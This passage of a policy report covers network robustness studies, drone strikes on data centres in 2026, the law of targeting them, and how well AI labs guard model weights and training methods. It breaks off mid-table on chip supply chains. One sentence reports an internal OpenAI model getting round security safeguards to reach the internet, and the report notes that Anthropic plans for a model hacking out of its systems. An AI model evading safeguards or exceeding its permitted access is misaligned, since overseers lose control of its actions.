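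Hubs no longer protect against random failures in this model, because a hub may rely on a partner with only one or two links, and it fails when that partner is cut off. The more unevenly the links are distributed, the more easily random failures bring down the pair of networks.

*Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) describes a real blackout in which, according to researchers, some communication switches lost power and substations then failed because nobody could control them. But it also notes that the model assumes random networks, whereas real power grids and communication networks are not random.

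### Whether real networks have this shape

Critics have questioned both the data and the engineering behind the scale-free model. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly 1,000 real networks and found that only 52% qualified as scale-free even when indirect evidence counted, although the evidence was somewhat stronger for some technological networks. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) replies that many more networks qualify once the test allows for their limited size. The number of links at each node alone doesn't determine how a network responds to attack, so the dispute matters less for security than it may seem.

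*The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) compared networks whose nodes had exactly the same numbers of links but different wiring. One had its hubs in the centre, as scale-free models usually do. Another resembled Abilene, an American academic network. A few fast links joined the routers in its core, and its highly connected routers were at the edge. The Abilene-like network carried over 100 times as much traffic as the hub-centred one. Even after losing many of its most important routers, it carried more than the hub-centred network did when intact.

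Engineers have good reasons to put the Internet's highly connected routers at its edge. A router can handle many slow links or a few fast ones, but not many fast ones, and long cables are expensive. Losing a highly connected router at the edge cuts off only local users. Doyle and colleagues consider the Internet much more vulnerable to attackers who hijack its working parts, for example with worms, than to those who remove them.

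Willinger, Alderson and Doyle (2009) argue in *Mathematics and the Internet* that the hubs in early maps of the Internet were partly measurement errors. Researchers had relied on traceroute, a tool that lists the addresses data passes through on the way to its destination. One router can have several addresses, so it may appear on the map as several routers. Some networks also hide their internal structure, so many separate machines look like one enormous hub. The Internet thresholds in the table above and the 3% in the original paper are therefore doubtful.

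The evidence on power grids is better. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated 40 areas of the eastern US grid, with between 336 and 1,473 nodes each. Their model used the physics of circuits, in which power from a failed line spreads over all the parallel routes and can overload equipment far away. Losing the ten nodes that carried the most power, at most 3% of the nodes in any area, cut off 72% of the electricity supply, compared with an average of 20% when ten nodes were lost at random.

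So the difference between accidents and attacks also appears in a realistic model, even though grids aren't scale-free. The simpler models are less reliable at identifying the worst targets. Hines and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the number of connections lost and the size of the blackout, and some attacks that cut less than 10% of the connections to generators caused very large blackouts. Attacks on lightly loaded nodes cut off only about 5% of the supply in the more realistic simulation, although an earlier model by Wang and Rong had suggested they could do the most harm.

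More realistic models also change the conclusion about interdependence. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues connected a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, to a communication network and let 5% of the nodes fail at random (*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, 2014). Closer connections usually reduced the damage, even when a local power cut could disable the communication equipment, because operators could see overloads and cut demand before equipment failed. Connections increased the damage only if losing communications immediately shut down the local power equipment, which good engineers try to prevent with batteries and other backups.

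These results for coupled networks apply to random failures. The benefit may not carry over to a deliberate attack, because an attacker who got into the communication network could misuse the controls that normally limit a blackout. According to *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), some interconnection also makes the largest cascades less likely but small ones more common.

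### Which assumptions fit AI data centres

Percolation thresholds are barely relevant to AI data centres that only serve customers, because each site can work alone. The simple calculation with shares is a better guide. The overload models are relevant if other sites take over a disabled site's customers.

Training across several sites fits the network models better. In conventional training the sites are in series, because every step needs all of them. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo makes the sites more like parallel ones, but its central synchroniser is a hub that they all depend on.

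The model of two interdependent networks fits data centres only partly. Data centres depend heavily on the grid, but the grid seldom depends on an AI data centre for its controls. Their effect on the grid may still matter at the largest sites, because a campus that suddenly stops drawing a gigawatt leaves the grid operator with surplus power to manage. Generators and batteries at the data centre can interrupt a cascade, but only while their fuel and charge last.

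The grid simulations also show why it is hard to judge whether two sites are independent. Data centres 100 kilometres apart may get their power through the same few substations, and losing those could shut down both. A map of the lines may not reveal this, because the damage from losing a substation depends on how much power flows through it. To check that its sites are independent, a developer needs the grid operator to simulate the loss of the busiest substations.

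## What attacks on data centres did in 2026

In 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March, Russian drones hit data centres in Kyiv in September, and Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's data centres in Russia in October. There is now some evidence of how cloud companies cope when an attacker chooses which sites to destroy.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE before dawn on 1 March, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader. Another drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first time a country deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime, but describes Iran's targeting of the Bahrain site as less certain. Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and that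 water used to fight fires caused further damage in some places (quoted in Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

The Stack reports that two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region and one zone in Bahrain went down. The zones in an Amazon region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, so a drone that can cross the Gulf can reach any of them. Computing, storage and database services became unreliable in both countries. The services affected included banking, payments, delivery apps and business software, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

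The disruption stayed mostly local. Chan contrasts it with Amazon's earlier software failures, which had caused outages around the world. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, Amazon advised customers to move out of its Bahrain region after the first zone there failed, and most had done so by the time a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline. The month or so between the two failures probably let them save a great deal of data.

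In early March, Amazon expected to need "at least a day" to fully restore power and connections (The National, 2026). By 30 April, its estimate had grown to several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026), and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE.

On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon gave up on restoring data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones, so by then the damage extended to all three. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. In late October, EnterpriseAM's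 *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported no further progress.

In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody could verify this independently (Altawell 2026, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*), so it is unclear how much of the damage there dates from the spring.

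### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

Russia damaged an important data centre in Kyiv in July and began a more systematic campaign on 23 September. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target* reports that Russia's defence ministry claimed strikes that day on two data centres, New-Telco and United DC. By early October, Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

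About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems after the first day's attack. Damage to one traffic exchange in the capital disrupted internet and telephone services in two regions far to the west. The hosting company MiroHost lost the whole data centre that housed its Ukrainian equipment, and another host, Cityhost, lost part of its equipment.

Yet the attack affected only about one MiroHost customer in 20. In Scientific American, Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) attributes this to computing capacity that MiroHost had reserved in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia in case of an attack. MiroHost's founder, Oleksandr Olshansky, told a Ukrainian outlet that 90–95% of the company's customers were already using infrastructure outside Ukraine, so MiroHost did not have to move most of them in an emergency. Olshansky told Stokel-Walker that the company had in effect doubled its capacity in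 preparation.

The telecoms company Datagroup is a clearer example of spare capacity taking over. After a Russian strike damaged its Kyiv data centre on 25 September, the company said all services continued from backup sites it had set up beforehand, according to Censor.NET's *Russia continues attacking data centres* (2026).

Recovery times varied widely. By the morning of 24 September, network operators said they had nearly finished emergency repairs, according to the Ukrainian news site Ekonomichna Pravda (2026), but new strikes caused further outages that day. MiroHost could give no date for restoring its Kyiv site. Cityhost had backups but still had to get them running on hardware abroad, and it couldn't say how long that would take. The trade news site Mediasat, a Cityhost customer, kept its website online but lost its newsroom email, according to its article *Ukrainian web host Cityhost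 reports outages after Kyiv data center attack* (2026).

Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents a Ukrainian internet exchange, told The Kyiv Independent that it would be extremely difficult to cut off the whole country. He expects operators to go down for a few hours at a time. Operators can limit the damage by having duplicate equipment and routes in several places, but many can't afford to.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

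Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's five data centres in four days. On 8 October they started a fire at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, that shut down the whole site. On 9 October they disabled several modules at Kaluga. On 11 October they shut down the Vladimir site, which draws 40–50 megawatts and has room for 2,880 server racks, according to The Free Press Journal. It was unclear at first whether Ukraine had meant to hit the Sasovo data centre, because it occupies part of a former machine-tool factory, but the next two strikes make an accident unlikely.

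The campaign then moved on to other companies. On 14 October a drone hit a Sberbank data centre at Balakovo, in the Saratov region, and on 18 October another drone hit a data centre near St Petersburg run by the internet company VK.

The Vladimir strike disrupted more than 80 services. Yandex's voice assistant, music and video calls failed, as did much of its cloud, including databases, storage and the interface other companies use to access its language model, YandexGPT. Users also reported problems with banking apps, ride-hailing and retail chains. The drones also damaged electrical substations and cut power to parts of the city. The earlier outage at Sasovo affected Russian Railways, a mobile operator and several news organisations.

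Russia's digital minister said that Yandex had moved its most important systems to reserve sites it had already prepared, and that the ministry had helped it find more space. Drivers for Yandex's taxi service fell back on taking orders by phone call and receiving addresses by text message.

A senior Sberbank representative said the attack had not affected the bank's operations, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. But the Council on Foreign Relations describes the Balakovo site as still under construction. If so, Sberbank probably had little running there, and the case is weak evidence that its backups work. VK also said its services ran normally.

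On 29 October, Yandex announced that it had restored the key functions of all its services, which took three weeks. According to a company broadcast summarised by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), its engineers restored cloud customers' access to their data by setting up a new availability zone in 13 days, which normally takes months.

Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud* reports that by 10 November Yandex had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. It said the other 2.84% could not be recovered because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data. Yandex now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines, though customers can opt out.

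Yandex Disk, which stores users' photos and documents, did better because it kept copies of each file at different sites. By 30 November users could reach 99.99% of their data, and Yandex had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost. Restoring access took several weeks because engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and then repair damaged file fragments.

On 2 November President Vladimir Putin signed a decree requiring commercial data centre operators to reserve 10% of their capacity for approved services that must survive attacks and internet shutdowns. A 10% reserve is too small to replace one of five equal sites, so it can protect only a short list of services.

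### The supercomputers at Sasovo and Vladimir

Of these attacks, the Yandex strikes came closest to AI training. Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and Vladimir housed the third, Galushkin. Yandex uses them to train its models, including YandexGPT. All three run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace because of sanctions.

On 26 October, Yandex said that all three machines at Sasovo were undamaged and that it had already moved them to new locations, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported. Yandex can install them in different places because they are separate machines, not one linked cluster, according to a source cited by the technology site CNews (2026). Before Yandex's statement, Tom's Hardware had judged from the size of the fire that the machines were unlikely to have survived, and the Council on Foreign Relations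 had expected the strikes to set back Russian AI.

The company gave no restart date, but even by its own account all three machines were out of use for at least two weeks. It has not said whether this interrupted a training run.

If Yandex's account is true, a strike can close a data centre without destroying its most valuable part, the chips. But the owner still needs another site with enough power and cooling to run them. These machines were also small by current standards, and the most powerful of the three now ranks 101st in the world.

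### What separates a short outage from a lasting loss

| Company | What the attacks damaged | What it had elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datagroup | One data centre | Backup sites ready to run | All services continued |
| MiroHost | Its only site in Ukraine | Capacity in three countries | About one customer in 20 affected |
| Cityhost | Part of its equipment at one site | Backups, but no machines running them | Some services down, no recovery date |
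| Yandex | Two sites stopped, a third partly disabled | Two other sites, reserve sites and some backups | Key functions back in three weeks, 2.84% of cloud customers' data lost |
| Amazon, UAE | Two sites hit, all three zones eventually affected | Other regions, for customers who used them | Data held only in one zone lost, region not fully restored |
| Amazon, Bahrain | Two zones, a month apart | Other regions, for customers who used them | Data held only in the region lost |

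The permanent losses that Amazon and Yandex have admitted all involved data with no usable copy beyond the damaged equipment. A copy in another region would have prevented them. Keeping one is cheap compared with spare computing capacity, but Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted by Stokel-Walker, says many customers don't spread their work across regions because of the extra cost and complexity. Yandex has partly addressed this by making backups automatic, so customers now have to choose to go without them.

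Backups preserve data but don't keep a service running. Cityhost had backups and still went down, and Yandex Disk users couldn't open some files for weeks even though the company had copies. Datagroup avoided an outage because it had working equipment at other sites as well as the data. An AI developer that lost its only large data centre would also go offline, even if it had a copy of its weights in a vault.

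Most of these companies had planned for the loss of one site, and the worst results came when an attacker hit several sites before the owner could repair the first. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain went beyond what its multi-zone services "are designed to withstand". Yandex had to move work from its Sasovo and Vladimir sites to others while its Kaluga site was also damaged.

Unlike a burst pipe, a strike is also a warning that more may follow. The first strikes in Bahrain and Russia should have greatly raised everyone's estimate of the chance of another. The customers who left Bahrain in March acted on this warning. Yandex had one day between the first strike and the second, which was too little time to move much.

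Recovery time also depends on the type of damage. Companies can often get round a broken cable or a power cut within a day, as some of the Kyiv networks did, but they have to replace burnt or flooded servers. Access to safe sites nearby may explain why Yandex recovered faster than Amazon, even though it lost more of its network. Yandex could open a new zone elsewhere in a very large country. Amazon had to rebuild within range of the same attacker to restore service inside Bahrain or the UAE, and the fighting flared up again in July. Neither company has published enough detail to settle this.

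### How far the lessons apply to AI

Nearly all the damaged sites ran ordinary cloud, hosting or network services. Nobody has reported that a strike stopped the training of a frontier model. The cases are most useful as a guide to inference, which, like those services, is easy to move between sites. But even for inference, a larger site is harder to replace. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has more than 20 times the power of the Yandex site at Vladimir, and a developer that lost a campus that large could not expect to find a replacement in 13 days.

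The cases are less useful for predicting how an attack would affect training. A developer with a recent checkpoint stored in another region would still have to assemble another cluster before resuming, and none of these cases is a good basis for estimating how long that would take.

The damage reports may also be unreliable, because most come from the companies attacked or from governments at war. Companies have reason to play down their losses to customers and shareholders, and attackers have reason to exaggerate the damage. Amazon declined to answer questions beyond its status updates. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, noted in October that the true scale of the damage to Yandex was unknown. Satellite images show damage and signs of fire on the roof at Sasovo, according to UA.News' *Yandex cannot specify a timeline for the restoration of its data centers*, but they can't show how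 many servers survived underneath. Outsiders can confirm outages more easily than destroyed equipment, so there is better evidence of which services failed than of what the attackers destroyed.

The attackers' gains are even harder to establish. Kahn reports that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but nobody has said publicly whether the Gulf strikes affected any of it. Construction of more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has continued without broad stoppages, according to analysts cited by EnterpriseAM, though insurance now costs much more. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy suggested that the Yandex strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns.

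### When a data centre is a lawful target

Military gain matters in law as well as in strategy. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a data centre has to meet two conditions to be a lawful target:

1. Through its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

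Even if it meets both, a separate rule forbids an attack that is likely to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected advantage.

According to UA.News, Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, says a data centre might be a lawful target if it stores military intelligence or runs military AI tools, but hosting bots or propaganda accounts would not be enough. Zelenskyy's claim about bots would therefore not have justified the Yandex strikes even if it had been true.

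None of the three campaigns clearly passes the test on the public evidence. An Iranian news agency said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because such centres support enemy military and intelligence work, but it isn't known whether that site did. Russia said New-Telco carried traffic for Ukraine's defence ministry and United DC served Ukraine's security agencies. The Kyiv Independent could not verify this, and Ukraine's foreign minister called the sites civilian infrastructure that carries warnings of air attacks. UA.News said Ukraine's strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, but Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thinks they probably broke the law. The attackers may have had unpublished intelligence, so a firm verdict isn't possible in any of these cases.

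Spare capacity may not give a data centre any legal protection. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that lawyers must judge the advantage of destroying a site without regard to backups, even if another site can take over at once. This is open to dispute, since a backup's existence is arguably one of the "circumstances ruling at the time".

The test applies only during an armed conflict. A state that bombed a rival's AI project in peacetime, which the MAIM proposal envisages as a last resort, would first have to justify using force. The obvious justification, self-defence, would be hard to argue if the rival had not finished training its model.

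The word "use" is the most awkward part of the test for AI companies. Kahn notes that the Pentagon runs military networks on the same commercial clouds that serve banks and ride-hailing apps. The Intercept (2026) warns that the spread of military AI could multiply the number of lawful targets within the United States. If an army's requests can go to any of 20 sites that run a model, an enemy could argue that all 20 contribute to military action. Spreading the model across more sites would then make it harder to destroy, but would also expose more civilian data centres to the claim that they are lawful targets.

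Governments also have a duty to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian property under their control from attack. For example, they could run military copies of a model in facilities away from the data centres that banks and hospitals rely on. RAND's design for isolated inference sites would suit this, although the separate buildings would be easier for an enemy to single out.

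## Whether model weights can be kept from state spies

Stealing model weights leaves no visible damage, so outsiders have to judge developers' defences mostly from what the developers disclose and what insiders tell reporters.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not state-sponsored hackers. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

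*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Rosen said that neither company fully meets SL3, which is itself well below the level needed to stop China.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the rating in the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

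Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine software flaws nobody else knows about. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the 186-page document, also explains that the company designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and explicitly left such insiders and states out of scope.

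The risk report lists ten controls on access to the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave, approval by two people, and a rule that only software on an approved list can run. These resemble parts of the draft SL5 standard. The report's public version withholds caveats about six of the ten, which is reasonable because they would help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't tell how strong the controls are or how completely the company applies them.

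### What Anthropic has changed

In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its security. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

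OpenAI had taken some of the same steps earlier. By mid-2025 it kept much of its technology on offline systems and required specific approval for any connection to the internet, according to Babel's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a more costly measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws to slow frontier AI development and described what the company was doing voluntarily. It had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, summarises the security measures:

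- Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.
- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It had set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more research into similar environments.
- It was replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, partly written by its model Claude.

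Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

The restricted clusters are probably the most important of these measures, because they put fewer people and less software near the weights. They seem similar to the weight enclaves of the SL5 draft, but Anthropic has not said whether they have shielded racks or vetted custodians, or whether each sits in a single building. The 18,000 fixes represent a lot of work, but a company that finds that many flaws with the help of AI may have many left, and a state can search for them with similar tools. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI is now finding across the industry.

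Six weeks is a lot to give up for a company whose closest American rivals are within a few months of it. Amodei puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. But six weeks is much less time than it takes to put up a shielded building or develop a new generation of chips. A company that must give up part of its lead for every improvement in security is unlikely to reach SL5 this way unless its rivals slow down too.

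Developers now also have to guard against their own models. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic also lists a model hacking its way out of the company's systems among the risks it must plan for. Blocking outgoing traffic helps against both spies and models. However, laboratories also use models to find and fix security flaws, and these models need access to the systems they might attack.

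### The record of theft and intrusion

Nobody has shown publicly that a state has stolen the weights of a current frontier model. The Israeli news site Ynet notes that the December report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had succeeded at either company. There have been other losses, including several intrusions and the one or two leaks RAND had counted by 2024.

In 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI said officials and data centre operators had told it that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a top US technology company's AI data centre. TIME's coverage of the claim did not name the company or say what the attackers took, so it could have been weights, code or something less valuable.

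In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key. According to ai.rud.is, the key let them query Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach the weights or any customer data.

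Two more cases followed in October. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

In the other case, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws.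 Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

None of the 2026 intruders is known to have reached the weights, which suggests that the systems holding them are better separated than the rest of the company. But none of the three intrusions was a state operation, as far as anyone has said. Two of the intruders got in through a supplier's platform or software, and a state could do the same. What the intruders reached would also be useful to a state. An intelligence service looking for an employee to recruit could learn a lot from salary records and private messages, and a microphone in the right room could pick up plans and research results that aren't in the weights file.

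### Why the lack of known thefts is weak evidence

The public would learn of a theft only if the owner or an intelligence agency detected and disclosed it. A state has no reason to publish stolen weights or sell access to them. It can use them for military work or research on its own servers, where no outsider will see the model's output. The victim might never notice the theft, or might keep quiet to avoid alarming customers or revealing how it found out.

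A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that, before looking at the record, an analyst puts the chance that some state has stolen a frontier model at 30%, and thinks the public would have heard about such a theft with a probability of 20%. Hearing nothing should then lower the 30% only slightly:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

If the public would have heard about nine in ten thefts, the same silence would lower the estimate from 30% to about 4%. The 30% is invented, but the result depends mainly on how likely a theft is to become public, which is probably unlikely when a skilled state is responsible.

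A state might also hold encrypted copies of weights that it can't read yet. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. ProtoThema reports a worry that foreign services are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it later. They could collect weights the same way when a developer sends them between sites. Most models would be out of date by the time a spy could read them, but an old model without its safeguards could still help someone plan a cyberattack.

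### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through a method called distillation. The rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The resulting model has different weights and may be weaker than the original, but the rival needs only the access that the developer sells to the public.

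Anthropic says that actors linked to the Chinese company Alibaba illicitly distilled Claude to improve Alibaba's Qwen models. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company attributed 151 million interactions with Claude between May and July 2026 to these actors, and called this the largest illicit distillation campaign so far. If the campaign ran for all three months, that is about 1.6 million interactions a day. The attribution comes from Anthropic itself, which competes with Alibaba. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025.

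Anthropic's risk report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and noticeably improves the copying model at coding, cyberattacks or biology. By that measure, a campaign far smaller than the one attributed to Alibaba could succeed.

The main defence is to hide how the model reaches its answers, because its reasoning is especially useful for training another model. Anthropic shows users a summary of the reasoning. It also has a smaller model paraphrase and shorten the text that its Fable 5 model writes between tool uses. To test these defences, the company trained base models on transcripts from its own service. ai.rud.is reports that the defences clearly reduced what the base models learned about coding and cyberattacks, but results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately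 trying to get round them.

A developer could close this route by refusing to sell access to its best model, as the SL5 draft assumes it would, but few companies can afford that for long. Anthropic acknowledges that better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive, because the legitimate service becomes less useful to a rival. A developer that improves these defences therefore needs to protect its weights better at the same time.

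### Learning the methods

A state with plenty of chips may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer trained them. RAND calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques, designs and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. According to RAND, such improvements halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace still holds, stealing the latest methods would cut the compute a developer needs by a factor of about 2.8 if its own methods are a year out of date, and by a factor of eight if they are two years out of date.

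In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's earlier work on protecting weights to the protection of insights. They identified 44 ways to obtain insights, in nine categories, compared with 38 for weights. A developer can lock up a weights file because it is a single digital object, but insights are scattered through code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them.

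They propose five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Insight security level | Main measures |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and established company practice, with access on a need-to-know basis |
| 3 | Formal classification, separate compartments for different insights, controls on insiders, divided networks, checks on suppliers |
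| 4 and 5 | Isolated systems and buildings, intensive vetting, separate supply chains, limits on remote work, travel and communication |

The central measure is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people know a complete method. Someone who bribes one researcher then gets only part of it. OpenAI has used a version of this since 2024. According to Babel, staff developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that colleagues belonged to the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in shared offices.

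Researchers make progress by telling one another what worked. At the upper security levels, they would lose much of their freedom to do this, as well as the freedom to work from home or travel as they like. Some would probably leave for a less restrictive company, taking what they remembered with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights are worth protecting, and do not recommend the top level for everything. They add that some of the strictest measures might need government support and years of preparation.

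How much a weight enclave achieves therefore depends on who is trying to steal the weights. A terrorist group or a small state with few chips can't use a training method, so guarding the weights protects most of what it could use. China has large AI companies that train their own models. Stolen weights would save them time and money, but stolen methods would help them with every model they trained afterwards. Guarding the weights would slow China down without denying it the technology.

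### Whether SL5 is within reach

The SL5 task force's target of being ready by 2028 or 2029 depends on companies starting the slow work now. Sceptics, including some of the experts RAND interviewed, think no private company can hold off a determined state, however early the company starts.

In 2024 RAND wrote that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require investment to start immediately. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Five years from the first draft of the SL5 standard, in March 2026, would be 2031. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) noted that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve from month to month. Arnold wants the government to treat leading laboratories as strategic national assets.

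The requirements for SL5 will also change, because it is defined by what the best attackers can do, so a site that would have met it in 2026 might not meet it in 2029. Anthropic expects models to help attackers faster than defenders can improve. It also expects its own exposure to grow as it adds data centres run by companies whose security varies.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Few people seem to believe that a company could reach SL5 entirely alone, and the dispute is mainly about whether one could do it with help. Like RAND, the task force accepts that companies may need the government's help. Rosen and Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, both want laboratories and government to do more. Rosen says companies would benefit from classified threat assessments, and Neuberger says laboratories could do much more and should be required to.

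The answer depends largely on whether the layers of defence are independent. RAND would require eight at SL5. Suppose a state has an even chance of getting through each one. If the layers are independent, it gets through all eight once in 256 attempts on average, and five attempts give it about a 2% chance of success. But suppose each attempt also carries a 10% chance of finding a single person or component that lets it bypass all eight, such as a senior administrator or a chip altered in the factory. Its chance over five attempts then rises to about 42%, and a ninth layer of the same kind would hardly reduce it. The task force's case rests on removing such bypasses through rules like two-person control, while the sceptics believe that a state with enough time will always find one.

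A government could test who is right by giving an experienced team of its own, with access to insiders and suppliers, a year or more to steal a dummy file from a complete enclave. If several such teams failed, the sceptics' claim would be much harder to defend, but if one got the file through a route that nobody had listed, there would be much less reason to rely on the eight layers. Nobody has yet announced a complete SL5 site on which to run the test.

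Other evidence should arrive sooner. Developers that hope to be ready by 2028 or 2029 would have to order chips with the necessary security features very soon, and start work on shielded buildings and vetted teams. If none has done so by the end of 2027, no developer will have made the early start this schedule requires, even if the design is sound. Intelligence agencies may already know whether a rival state holds an American model's weights. A confirmed theft from a company at SL3 would be little evidence about SL5, since RAND never expected SL3 to stop a state, but developers would learn which of their defences had failed.

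The evidence supports the sceptics only about the present. The leading laboratories can't reliably stop a capable state from stealing weights, as Anthropic itself says, but whether they could by 2029 is still open. Until a complete site has withstood a serious attempt at theft, a developer should assume that a leading state can get the weights of any model it wants badly enough, and should decide before training which models it could not accept having stolen.

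## How attackers and defenders act on the chip supply chain

A state that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them, and every developer needs new chips to train its next model. The suppliers of those chips are much more geographically concentrated than the data centres. An attacker who wants to hold back a whole country's AI industry, or who can't reach its data centres, may therefore look for a target in the chip supply chain.

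### The stages and their suppliers

An AI chip has three main components. The logic does the computing, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. Logic factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and pure gases such as helium. To run the finished chips, a data centre needs transformers and a source of electricity, which at some sites means gas turbines.

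The replacement times in the table are rough estimates.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Where they are based | Time to replace lost output |
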